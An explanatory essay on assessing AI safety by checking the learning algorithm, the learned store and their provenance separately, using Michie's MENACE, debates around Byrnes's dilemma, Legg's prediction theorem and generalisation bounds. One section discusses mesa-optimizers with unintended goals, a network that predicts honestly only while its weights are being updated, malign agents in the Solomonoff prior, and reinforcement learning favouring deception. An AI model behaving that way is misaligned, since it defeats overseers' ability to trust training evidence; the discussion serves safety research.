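# Separating the learning algorithm from the learned knowledge when assessing whether an AI system is safe

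## What a learning algorithm is, what it stores, and how each can be checked

In machine learning, people write only part of what determines a program's behaviour. They write one procedure that learns a set of values from data, and another that uses those values to pick a move, label an image or produce text. A large language model can hold a trillion of these values, but a basic version of the procedure that learns them takes a few hundred lines of code.

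Anyone assessing whether an AI system is safe has to examine both its learning algorithm and the knowledge it has learned. The algorithm is short enough for a competent programmer to read in an afternoon, but the learned knowledge is enormous and nobody wrote it. Evidence that the algorithm is safe may not show that the learned knowledge is safe.

The *learning algorithm* is the human-written procedure that changes the learned store in response to data or experience. The *learned store* is whatever the algorithm fills in and the system later uses, such as table entries, rules or the weights of a neural network (the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next). The *training data* are the examples or experience the algorithm uses to fill the store. The *inference procedure* is the human-written code that uses the store to turn an input into an output.

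Training can be written as S = A(D, r), where A is the learning algorithm, D is the training data, r is the random choices made during training, and S is the resulting store. The system's response to an input x is I(S, x), where I is the inference procedure. Because A does not appear in I(S, x), the learning algorithm affects behaviour after training only through S. Two systems with identical code can therefore behave quite differently if their stores differ.

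### Matchboxes that learn noughts and crosses

Around 1960 Donald Michie, a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh with little access to a computer, built a learning machine called MENACE out of matchboxes and coloured beads. It plays noughts and crosses and always moves first. Each box stands for one position in which the machine has to choose a move, and each colour of bead in the box stands for one legal move. A human operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it, draws a bead at random and plays the move for that colour.

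Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, counted 287 distinct positions, treating rotations and reflections as the same position. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Machine Learning Explained*, counted 304, and every rebuild he found on the web also has 304 boxes: one for the machine's first move, 12 for its second, 108 for its third and 183 for its fourth. The fifth move needs no box because only one square is left. The figures below follow Brooks.

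The learning rule is very short. After a loss, the operator removes the beads drawn in that game. After a draw, the operator returns each bead to its box with one extra of the same colour, and after a win, with three extra. At the start, the first box holds four beads of each colour, and boxes for the second, third and fourth moves hold three, two and one of each. Michie chose these numbers so that late moves, which contribute more to the result, would change fastest, and a single loss can permanently remove a move from a fourth-move box.

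*Menace*, Oliver Child's article in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, describes one full game. MENACE opens in the top middle square and the human takes the centre. MENACE takes the top left corner and the human blocks at the top right. MENACE then plays middle left, and the human completes the diagonal and wins. The loss changes three boxes. The table lists their bead counts, calculated from the rule, and the last column shows how a win would have changed the same boxes.

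| Box | Move drawn | Before the game | After the loss | After a win instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty board | Side square | 4 of 12 beads (33%) | 3 of 11 (27%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Second move | Top corner | 3 of 12 (25%) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Third move | Middle left | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 9 (11%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

That is all of A for this machine. D is the opponent's moves and the results, r is the beads that happen to come out, and S is the beads left in the boxes.

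Brooks simulated MENACE to see how much D matters. He let it learn for 4,000 games from each of three opponents: one that moved at random, one that played perfectly, and an erratic one that made a quarter of its moves at random and played the rest perfectly. He then switched learning off and played 100,000 test games for each result. The figures are MENACE's percentages of wins, draws and losses.

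| MENACE learned from | Against the random player | Against the perfect player | Against the erratic player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 59 / 13 / 28 | 0 / 24 / 76 | 27 / 19 / 53 |
| The random player | 86 / 8 / 6 | 0 / 28 / 72 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| The perfect player | 71 / 15 / 14 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 38 / 48 / 14 |
| The erratic player | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0 / 99 / 1 | 56 / 42 / 2 |

The machines in the last three rows use the same learning rule. Against a perfect opponent, one loses 72 games in 100 and another loses none, and no one could tell which was which by reading the bead rule. The random draws also matter, though usually less. Results mostly varied by a few points between repeat runs, but a machine that had learned from the random player sometimes did less than half as well against the perfect player as an untrained machine.

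### Reading the boxes, playing the games, proving a property

*Inspection* means judging a part by reading it, either directly or with tools that describe its contents. According to Brooks, MENACE stores 1,087 bead counts, so reading them all at one per second would take about 18 minutes. Each count can also be understood on its own, because it sets the odds of a particular move in a particular position.

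An attentive reader of the rule could also see, before the first game, that nothing in it stops a box from running out of beads. Whether a box does run out depends on the opponent. Child's simulated machine lost so often to a perfect program that some boxes emptied. At times these included the box for the empty board, so MENACE "resigned" before making a move. Child added beads to that box, while Brooks changed the rule so that the last bead in a box always stays.

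*Output testing* means running a system on chosen inputs and judging it by what it does. Two players can fill nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer can run through every possible game. A tester who runs fewer games has to choose opponents, and the results can be misleading. In Brooks's tests, the machine that learned from the perfect player never lost to it, but lost 14% of its games to an opponent that blundered. A perfect opponent never makes the bad moves that lead to certain positions, so the boxes for those positions keep their starting beads. This is a small example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs seen in training or testing and those met in use.

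*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that an artefact meets a specification for every input the specification covers. A *specification* is an exact statement of what counts as correct or safe behaviour. Take the specification "MENACE never marks an occupied square". At the start each box holds only colours that stand for empty squares. The operator only ever removes beads or adds beads of a colour that has just come out of the same box. So no box can ever acquire an illegal colour, whoever the opponent is and however long the machine plays. The proof uses the rule and the starting beads, and nobody has to look at what the machine has learned. (It does assume that the operator's chart for turning colours into squares is right. The chart belongs to the inference procedure.)

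"MENACE never loses" is another matter, because its truth depends on the beads. The proof works backwards from the end of the game:

- A finished game is safe if MENACE has not lost it.
- A position with MENACE to move is safe if its box holds at least one bead and every colour in the box leads to a safe position. With one square left, the forced move must lead to one.
- A position with the opponent to move is safe if every legal reply leads to a safe position.

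If the proof shows that the empty board is safe, a machine using this store cannot lose. All three of Brooks's trained machines would fail this check, which would identify the box and the colour at fault. Random testing is weaker. After 4,000 games, Brooks found as many as 6,500 beads of one colour in a single box. One losing bead among them would be drawn about once in 6,500 visits to that box, so a few hundred test games would probably miss it.

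A small change in the learning rule changes what we can prove. Michie later simulated the machine on a computer, using odds instead of beads. After each game, the program multiplied the odds of each chosen move by a positive number, above one for a win and below one for a loss. Odds that start above zero therefore stay above zero, however many games the move loses. It follows from the rule alone that, rounding aside, no amount of training can produce stored odds that rule out losing. In Michie's trials against a random opponent, neither of two duplicate runs became infallible, though he attributed this to overly strong reinforcement.

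### From a thousand numbers to a trillion

Michie's design required the choice-points to be few enough to list one by one. Language models are far from meeting that condition. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its store. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, anyone has been able to download them since 29 October 2026. The model uses only a fraction of them at each step, 49 billion according to the company's figure in ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* and about 52 billion according to the model card that news.at cites. This doesn't make the store much easier to read, because different steps use different parts of it.

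The code for the learning algorithm is tiny by comparison. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is 200 lines of Python that train and run a small language model of the same general family as the large ones. He says the file contains the full algorithmic content needed and that "everything else is just efficiency". The software developer Simon Willison (2023) counted about 600 lines in Karpathy's earlier nanoGPT, which trains medium-sized models.

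Neither program trained Mistral Large 4. A production system needs much more code to spread the work over many processors, prepare the data and run later rounds of training. Even on a generous estimate of a million lines of code, the model would have a million stored numbers for every line, and a person reading one number a second would need nearly 32,000 years to read them all.

Size is only part of what makes a network's stored knowledge hard to check. The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's post, reports that his small model has 4,192 parameters. A patient person could read them all in 70 minutes but would learn very little. Unlike a bead count, which belongs to a particular move in a particular position, a single network weight has no label to show what it is for.

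So reading the store directly no longer works at scale. Reading the learning algorithm still works, although researchers dispute how much that helps with safety. Output testing can cover only a sample of possible inputs. Even Karpathy's toy model, which accepts up to 16 symbols from a set of 27, has about 8 × 10²² possible full-length inputs, and Mistral's model accepts up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. There are also too many inputs for a proof that checks them one at a time. Formal verification of a large store needs a method that covers many inputs in one step, and an exact specification to prove.

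### The algorithm, the store and the link between them

The third thing to check, besides the algorithm and the store, is *provenance*, the evidence that the stated algorithm produced a given store from the stated data, so that S = A(D, r). Each kind of check applies to each object, and MENACE is small enough that every cell in the table of checks and objects can be filled in.

| | Inspection | Output testing | Formal verification |
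|---|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Read the rule for adding and removing beads | Train many machines with the rule and play against each | Prove that no series of games can put an illegal colour in a box |
| Learned store | Open the boxes and count | Play this machine, with learning off, against chosen opponents | Prove that these beads allow no lost game |
| Provenance | Read the log of games and bead draws | Replay the log on a fresh machine and compare the boxes | Prove that the logged games and draws yield exactly these counts |

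Provenance matters because a proof about an algorithm applies to a particular store only if that algorithm alone produced it. Suppose a visitor drops a stray bead into one of the boxes. The proof about legal moves still holds for the rule, but the machine may now try to play on an occupied square. To apply the proof to this machine, someone has to show that its beads came from that rule and a legal starting mix, and that nothing else altered them.

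The record of how MENACE was trained is also incomplete. Michie reported that the machine became a good player within 220 games, but neither Brooks nor the others whose simulation reports he read could get it to learn nearly that well. Brooks suspects that Michie chose his training games carefully and then played more loosely. The published learning rule was not enough to reproduce the result without the training games.

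Mistral Large 4 raises a version of the same problem. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and, according to ITPro, said that the training run behind it was still going. A test of the preview is evidence about what the preview stored. It is also evidence about the weights Mistral released on 29 October only if someone can show that the preview used the same weights or that the differences do not matter.

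A store with good provenance can still be unsafe. A machine that learned from 4,000 games against the random player lost 72% of its games against a perfect player, and it would have done so even with a complete and accurate log of its training games.

### Stores that keep changing, and what "safe" means

Brooks tested a *frozen system*, whose learned store no longer changes once it is in use. Michie adjusted the beads after every game of his tournament, so his original was a *continuing learner*, a system whose learned store keeps changing in use. Each new store in a continuing learner depends on the previous store and the latest experience. A check that today's store has some property therefore covers tomorrow's store only if every update the algorithm can make preserves that property.

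Some properties of what a system has learned survive further learning. If MENACE has a store of beads that cannot lose, further play under the original rule will never change that, because there are no losses to remove beads, and draws and wins only add colours already in the box. Its win rate can still change, because every reward shifts the odds. This distinction matters to regulators deciding whether to approve products that keep learning after sale.

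"Safe" here means that the system's behaviour has some stated property. Some properties can be specified exactly, such as "never marks an occupied square". Others can't. Mistral says that its model refused 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks in the company's own tests, but "malicious" has no exact definition that a proof could use. People can label a set of requests and count the refusals, which gives a rate for those requests, but how the model would handle other requests remains a matter of judgement. The labels are also open to argument. Mistral points out that defenders often have to show that a software flaw is real before they can fix it, so the same answer may help an attacker or a defender.

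## Arguments over whether a readable algorithm makes a system safer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, complained in a 2022 tweet about systems made of billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. The complaint seems to imply that people could build AI out of something else, such as clean code that a person can read and check. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who works on the same risks, asked what that code would contain. He had earlier raised the question in the comments on Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), an essay about the hope of making AI safe by writing a beautiful algorithm.

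Byrnes uses the example that tires are usually black. If programmers wrote facts like this into the source code, they would also have to cover the many types of tires, the tires that aren't black, and the black ones that stop looking black when they get muddy. They would have to do the same for every other kind of object, and the code would become too long for anyone to understand. The Cyc project has been writing down common sense by hand since the 1980s, and systems that learn from data overtook it long ago.

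If the source code does not contain the facts, it must define an algorithm that learns them. The algorithm would learn that tires are usually black, for example, and put that fact in a store that nobody wrote. It could be short and clear, but GPT-3's learning algorithm was also short and clear.

A smaller store doesn't solve this problem. Byrnes considers one with 175,000 numbers, which people might be able to study one by one. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so the store would have fewer than nine numbers for each word and everything the adult knows about the thing it names. Replacing the matrices with a diagram of causes and effects doesn't help much either. The diagram would have 175 billion arrows, and a reader would face entries such as "Node 484280985 connects to Node 687664334 with weight 0.034".

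The dilemma is a good argument that a capable system needs a large store of learned knowledge. It doesn't settle whether people could read a large store in a better format, or whether a well-chosen algorithm could guarantee something about a store that nobody reads.

### Proposed ways out

One reply to Byrnes is that AI developers should use only learning algorithms whose products they can prove safe. Engineers who need a secure program similarly restrict how they write it, so that proofs about the finished code stay manageable, instead of trying to secure an arbitrary program from the internet.

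The reply uses the Collatz conjecture to illustrate the risk of letting training fill a store without restrictions. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Every number anyone has tried reaches 1, but nobody has proved that all of them do. An unrestricted store could contain a calculation that is just as hard to prove things about, and a proof about the whole system would then have to solve it.

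Other participants pointed out that mathematicians have proved a lot about the Collatz process, and that computers have checked every starting number up to 2⁷¹. Byrnes thought a better example was that it is easy to write a program that will definitely stop, but there are other programs for which nobody can even guess whether they stop.

He also described GPT-3's problem more exactly: its weights come from a learning algorithm with no known security-related invariants. An invariant is a property that every update preserves. The matchbox machine MENACE has one, because no update can put an illegal colour into a box. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by shifting each weight in the direction that reduces the error, is at least as easy to write down as Michie's bead rule, but it has no known invariant that would rule out dangerous behaviour. So the reply works only if the algorithm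 has a useful invariant as well as readable code, and its proponent accepted that the knowledge learned by such an algorithm would probably not be stored as 175 billion floating-point numbers. No one has yet shown that an algorithm restricted in this way could learn what GPT-3 learned.

A less demanding proposal is to make the format of the stored knowledge legible. The algorithm might store its knowledge as "concepts", for example, and people would know what a concept record contains and how the inference procedure uses it, even if there were a billion records. If researchers took a neural network apart and found that it was running a known method of inference on a huge Bayes net, a graph of quantities in which the arrows show what depends on what, they would count that as great progress even if they couldn't tell what most of the nodes meant. Someone who builds the system as a Bayes net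 has this knowledge from the start, and there are fewer places where unintended computations could go unnoticed. But a safety assessor usually needs to know what a record is about as well as how it works.

Others would accept an opaque *world model* (the learned part that predicts how the world behaves) as long as people can read the system's goals and be confident that they are the right ones. A superhuman system will learn many things that people don't understand, so an opaque world model may be unavoidable.

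This has two difficulties even in theory. First, a strange world model can redirect a clear goal. Suppose a system wants only paperclips, but believes that it lives in a simulation whose operators will make real paperclips if it takes some particular action. It will take that action, and nobody could have predicted this from the goal alone. Second, a goal such as "be kind to humans" has to be linked to whatever represents humans and kindness in the world model. Someone has to find those parts, and they may differ slightly from what people mean by the words. The values are therefore only as readable as the parts of the world model they refer to.

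Current language models don't have the required division anyway. What they know and how they decide are mixed together in the same weights.

### Can the code constrain every model it builds?

Johannes Mayer, who wants to understand intelligence well enough to write it as ordinary code, made a more ambitious claim in an exchange with Byrnes. He accepts that a world model will have many unlabelled parameters, but he wants the algorithm that builds it to have none. He argues that people who understood that algorithm could constrain it so that no world model it built would contain, for example, a dangerous mind. He worries that a system might model a person or an adversary so accurately that the model amounts to a copy, which could try to escape.

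Byrnes answered that machine learning already has most of this. People write all the code, including the code that defines every form the store can take, and unlabelled parameters appear only in the store's contents. All of this is true of language models, but nobody has learned from it how to make one safe.

One example Mayer gave of the control he expected to gain was a limit on the depth of a tree search, a planning method that considers possible actions, then the actions that could follow each of them, and so on. He thought such a limit was much easier to reason about than a limit on a black box's computing power. Byrnes agreed that people will always be able to make a system dumber. But nobody knows the depth at which dangerous plans become possible, and a dangerous plan may take fewer steps than the one the designers intended.

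Another example was an algorithm that finds the smallest set of concepts needed for a task, so that a system designing solar cells would never think about human psychology. But Byrnes argued that human psychology is useful for this task, because the best way to design a better solar cell includes getting people to provide money and laboratories. And an algorithm that can look at a street and learn that there are cars will also learn that there are people. Developers could remove people from the training data, which has drawbacks, or look for concepts of people in the learned knowledge, which again requires them to read that knowledge.

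Mayer also argued that it is easier to prove things about code than about a neural network. In the example discussed, researchers found a network that does modular arithmetic (the kind used for clock times) using Fourier transforms, while the obvious Python program for this is far easier to follow. Byrnes thought the example unrepresentative because the Python program has no unlabelled parameters. For image recognition, he would compare a network of 100 million weights with 5 million lines of Python containing a million nonsense variable names. He thought the Python might be somewhat easier to understand, but not by enough to matter.

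To work, a constraint like Mayer's needs a property that the designer can define before learning starts. The proof that MENACE never makes an illegal move covers every store the rule can produce, which is the kind of guarantee Mayer wants, and it works because Michie decided what each colour meant before the first game. Similarly, a designer can guarantee that a world model never exceeds a certain size, or that a search never exceeds a certain depth, because those properties belong to the format. Whether a world model contains a dangerous mind depends on what its contents mean, and nobody has translated that into a condition on nodes and arrows. Mayer said himself that he didn't know what the right property was. Until someone finds it, Byrnes has the stronger argument.

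### Labels, matrices and the size of the subject

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had argued in 2022 that logical and probabilistic models only look more readable than neural networks. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram is easy to follow, but mostly because of its labels. The mathematics would be the same if the nodes stood for room temperature, exercise and sleep, or if each label were a random string.

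In Wentworth's view, interpreting a model means working out what its internal parts correspond to in the world, which a label alone doesn't establish. If a node in a learned model is labelled "tree", someone still has to check that it responds to trees in general, just as they would for a neuron that seems to detect trees. He thought it might even be lucky that neural networks were becoming the dominant approach, since nobody is tempted to think they understand an unlabelled node.

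Several people, including Byrnes, thought he had gone too far. A probabilistic model that needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task is easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000, but the difference hardly matters if the figures are a trillion and a quadrillion. Byrnes expects any model with human-level general knowledge to be on that larger scale.

A researcher in probabilistic programming offered the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software and an epidemic simulator called GLEAMviz as large counterexamples. Each models part of the world in great detail, and its maintainers understand the code. However, people wrote these programs, so they belong on the first horn of Byrnes's dilemma. They show that hand-written knowledge can be bigger than one might fear and still be legible. An algorithm that wrote such programs from data would be a serious answer to Byrnes, but the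 researcher said this technology was in its infancy.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) gives the most direct defence of neural networks in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, arguing that they are hard to understand because of their subject matter. Text can be about anything, including things that don't or couldn't exist. Any model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 has to represent a great deal of this, so 1a3orn expects it to be hard to understand at first, whatever its design.

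1a3orn adds that matrices have some advantages over other brain-like designs known to be possible. Their calculations run in synchronized steps, and anyone can copy the weights or look up a single one. Cells that fire at irregular times, as in a brain, would be much harder to follow, and if the weights were stored in physical components, even measuring one could be a major job. 1a3orn also lists some early successes in reading networks, including an edit that made a language model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome, but accepts that most of the weights in large models remain unexplained.

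1a3orn's prediction is hard to test because nobody has built a different kind of model that predicts text equally well. The failure of every attempt so far counts in its favour. The prediction also fits the dilemma, since in both arguments the difficulty comes from how much there is to know.

### Legg's theorem about prediction

Wyeth thinks that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence probably exists. He expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise, and it isn't clear that having started from a short algorithm then makes the system any safer. He calls his essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification". It draws on the idea that perfectly compressed data look random, because any visible pattern would allow further compression, and on a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

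Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. The complexity K(ω) of a sequence ω is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A predictor p is a program with unlimited time, memory and data that reads the symbols so far and guesses the next one. Its complexity K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. The predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

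For any predictor, there is a sequence on which every guess is wrong. Each symbol in it is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the symbols before it. For example, a predictor that guesses 0 at the start and then always repeats the last symbol is wrong at every step of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

| Symbols so far | Guess | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
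| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 101010…, a very simple sequence, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong. In general, a program for the contradicting sequence needs only a copy of p and a few lines that run it and flip its answer. If those lines take c bits, then

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.

The theorem follows quickly. Suppose p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less. It can't learn its own contradicting sequence, so that sequence must have complexity greater than n. Therefore

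n < K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, and so K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can learn everything up to complexity n must have complexity of about n. Legg also shows that this bound is nearly the best possible. A predictor of about that size can work from the exact number of programs of length n or less that produce symbols forever. It runs all the short programs side by side, waits until that many have produced enough output, and then copies one that agrees with the data so far. The predictor's complexity comes from this number, which takes roughly n bits to write down.

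In the discussion of Byrnes's dilemma, one participant cited this theorem to claim that a learner must be as complex as a sequence to predict it. Legg proves the opposite in the same paper. For example, a random string of a million symbols followed by endless 0s is very complex, yet a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn it after some early mistakes. The theorem applies to predictors that can learn *all* sequences up to a given complexity.

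Legg also identifies the sequences that force a predictor to be complex, which are extremely slow to compute. A single predictor of fixed size can learn any sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the nth symbol within 2ⁿ steps, and this includes every sequence a person could hope to compute in practice. The predictor would be hopelessly slow, but the theorem concerns program length, and a short program is enough to learn all practical sequences.

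The bound also applies to the human-written code rather than the learned knowledge at issue in this debate, because Legg's predictor is the whole program before it sees any data. A short algorithm can still produce very complex knowledge, since the extra complexity comes from the data and the random choices.

Wyeth avoids this problem by applying the theorem after training. A language model can learn new patterns from the text in its prompt, and the predictor is then the inference code together with the trained weights. If the model could learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the code and weights together would need about n bits. The deduction is sound, but actual models can't learn every such sequence. A model that can process only a limited stretch of text at once can't learn the sequence 1 01 001 0001…, because the runs of 0s eventually become longer than that stretch.

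A simpler argument explains why the store has to be large. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ways to answer 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, so a system that gets them all right needs about 1,000 bits, except in the few cases where the answers follow a pattern. The inference procedure is short and people wrote it before training, so the bits must be in the store. This supports Byrnes without any theorem about prediction. The argument doesn't show that the store is unreadable, since people can read an encyclopaedia, which is also large.

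Legg also showed that in any consistent formal system, there is a limit on n beyond which nobody can prove that a given predictor can learn all sequences up to complexity n. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs until it found one and then output the predictor. That program would need only a fixed number of bits plus the few required to write down n, but its output must have complexity of about n, which is a contradiction for large n. For reasonable choices of formal system, Legg puts the limit at around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. The theorem rules out certain proofs that a predictor is powerful, but it doesn't apply to proofs that a system never does some particular thing.

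Wyeth still expects a deeper theory to lead to somewhat more elegant and much safer algorithms, because people could choose more wisely what the algorithms optimise. A commenter on his essay argued that designers can prevent particular failures, for example by putting a firm bound on a system's probabilities so that nobody can manipulate it with a tiny chance of an enormous reward. But the commenter added that a safe system has to avoid every serious failure, and that good understanding may only reveal how the system will go wrong.

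### When the store pursues something else

The code of a learning algorithm defines what training rewards. In the first stage of training a language model, the objective is to give high probability to the word that actually comes next. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that the training objective does not settle what the finished system will try to do.

Suppose developers train a network to steer a robot to the exit of a maze, using an algorithm that strengthens whatever earns reward. Planning ahead usually earns more reward, so if the network happens to develop a crude planner, training will probably make it a better one. A planner needs some criterion for ranking its plans, and the algorithm affects that criterion only through the rewards the plans earn. If the exit was green in every training maze, "go to the exit" and "go to something green" earn the same reward, so the reward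 does not favour the intended goal. The difference shows only when the robot meets a maze with a grey exit. In experiments, researchers have seen systems learn goals that differ from the intended ones.

Hubinger and colleagues called this kind of learned planner a *mesa-optimizer*. After training, the learning algorithm affects the system only through the store of learned knowledge, so any goal the system has must be there.

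More worryingly, a network could learn a goal that has nothing to do with the objective. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes how good prediction could be a means to some very simple goals. A network with such a goal would predict accurately as long as errors led to changes in its weights, and could stop once it expected no further changes. Its training record would look the same as that of an honest predictor.

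Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a related argument in 2016 about Solomonoff induction, which is about as transparent as a predictor can be. It considers every possible program and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then discards the programs that disagree with the data and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. No computer can do the exact calculation, but the whole method can be written in a few lines, and it is designed only to predict accurately.

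Christiano worries that some of the short programs simulate whole universes, and that intelligent beings may evolve in a few of those universes. Mark Xu (2020) restates the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, writing that these beings would have their own preferences and a reason to influence the vote. They could make their universe output correct predictions for a long time, then change the output when someone was about to base an important decision on it.

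The malign prior argument is far from describing any system in use, and people disagree about whether it works even in theory. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that beings inside a computer program can't carry out Solomonoff induction either, so it is unclear how they could find out what anyone using it would predict. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously, although he kept many reservations. Solomonoff induction doesn't account for being a calculation on a computer in the world it predicts, and he thinks an attacker might be able to exploit this. The argument matters for readable algorithms as long as what it describes is possible, because even someone who understood every line of a predictor could then miss an agent among the hypotheses it considers.

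Byrnes thinks this failure, in which an agent hides inside a world model, is unlikely and fairly easy to make even less likely. His reasons depend on the learning algorithm, so here he does draw a safety conclusion from readable code. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, he assumes that people know the algorithm, the structure of the model and the rules for changing it, and that only the contents are messy. He says this makes the safety problems much easier.

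*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (Byrnes, 2021) argues that a language model in its first stage of training can't improve its score by influencing the world, because it is guessing words that somebody has already written. It adds that the method of adjusting the weights also matters, because backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the error by following only the steps of the intended calculation. If the model happened to corrupt the computer's memory in a way that improved its score, trial-and-error learning would repeat and refine the trick, but backpropagation would be as likely to drop it as to keep it.

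A learned optimizer could still arise inside such a model, for instance as a search through different ways of guessing the next word. This doesn't worry Byrnes, because if the search uses a poor criterion, the model makes poor guesses until training corrects it. A model would be dangerous if it picked its calculations for their effects on the outside world, but he sees nothing in predictive training that pushes a model to do this.

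The protection can fail if people read the store and act on it while the model is still learning. Byrnes imagines investors who watch a model's internal forecasts and buy any share forecast to rise. Their purchases push the price up, so those forecasts come true. The investors ignore forecasts of a fall, and some of those turn out wrong. The model gradually stops forecasting falls, and its forecasts become self-fulfilling. The investors could avoid this by switching learning off before they look, by not acting on what they see, or by including their own purchases in the model's data.

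Byrnes calls his main claim, that predictive training won't produce a model that tries to affect the world, a low-confidence hunch. He is more confident about it for models with an explicit structure than for deep neural networks. A critic replied that a deceptive planner might appear because it is the simplest model that fits the data, even if training never rewards deception. Byrnes answered that a model with no ability to plan in the real world would be simpler still and would predict just as well. The critic doubted this, because a model that can represent the world and search through strategies may gain real-world planning with almost no added complexity. The disagreement is unresolved, and reading the learning algorithm won't resolve it, because the answer depends on what kinds of learned knowledge are simple for a network to represent.

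Even if Byrnes is right, his argument covers only the part of a system that learns by prediction. He regards the argument as a tiny step towards showing that a whole AI system is safe, and expects the worst problems to come from the part that decides which outcomes are desirable. Developers now usually follow a language model's predictive training with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the results of its actions. Byrnes agrees with his critic that reinforcement learning can favour deception, since a model may score higher each time it gets better at deceiving.

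## Theorems and proofs about the learning algorithm

Nobody knows before training what a learning algorithm will learn, but mathematicians can prove things that hold for anything it could learn. The best-known results limit how often the learned knowledge can be wrong, given enough examples, and they don't require anyone to inspect that knowledge.

### How many examples are enough

Let H be the set of all stores that the format allows, and |H| their number. The n training examples are drawn independently from a fixed source. A store's error is the probability that it gets a new example from that source wrong. Suppose some store in H makes no errors, and the learning algorithm always returns a store that gets all n training examples right.

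The risk is that a bad store, one with an error above e, gets every training example right by luck. A bad store gets one example right with probability less than 1 − e, so it gets all n right with probability less than (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−en). There are at most |H| bad stores, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H| exp(−en). To keep this probability at or below d, it is enough to have

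n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e.

With that many examples, the returned store has an error of at most e with probability at least 1 − d. Computer scientists call this a *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, bound.

With e = 0.01 and d = 0.001, ln(1/d) is about 7. A store of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, so ln|H| is about 693 and the algorithm needs about 70,000 examples. For a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, ln|H| is about 1.1 × 10¹³ and the algorithm needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ examples. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) puts the most efficient use of a computing budget at about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. That would give the trillion-parameter model 2 × 10¹³ tokens, about 1/55 of the number it needs. Raising the confidence by cutting d to one in a million adds only about 700 examples to either total.

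The proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm chooses among the stores that fit the data. So in this kind of theorem, a clear, well-understood algorithm gets the same bound as an obscure one if both use the same format and fit the same examples.

### Counting compressed size instead of parameters

The figure for a trillion parameters is huge because it treats every possible store alike, which the proof doesn't require. Before seeing the data, we can divide the permitted failure probability d unequally, giving each store h a share P(h), provided the shares total at most 1. If stores with short descriptions get larger shares, a store that compresses to C bits can have a share of roughly 2⁻ᶜ, and C ln 2 replaces ln|H|. A trillion-parameter store that compressed to 1,000 bits would need only about 70,000 examples.

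Language models always make some errors, so researchers start from the error on the training data:

true error ≤ training error + Δ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / 2n)

Here Δ is the gap between the best and worst possible scores on one example. A bound is *vacuous* if it is no better than the score for random guessing. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. They counted each document as a single example because the words in a document depend on one another. This left so few examples that they needed extreme compression. They let training adjust only a small number of values, which a fixed random formula turned into changes to the network's weights. The method worked for models with over 800 million parameters, but the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

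Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens as data points instead. They kept the training contexts fixed and bounded the model's average error in predicting new next tokens drawn from the same source. This gave them many more examples, so they could use ordinary compression to two to four bits per weight and still get useful bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that writes good text.

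Finzi and colleagues improved the formula and gave a typical calculation. They measure error in nats per token. A model with an error of x nats gives the correct token a probability of about exp(−x), as a geometric average. Guessing among 50,000 tokens has an error of about 11 nats. For a model with 20 training tokens per parameter, compressed to three bits per parameter, the bound adds about 1.8 nats to a training error of about 2. The model therefore gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 7 on its training text, and the bound guarantees a probability of about 1 in 45, compared with 1 in 50,000 for guessing.

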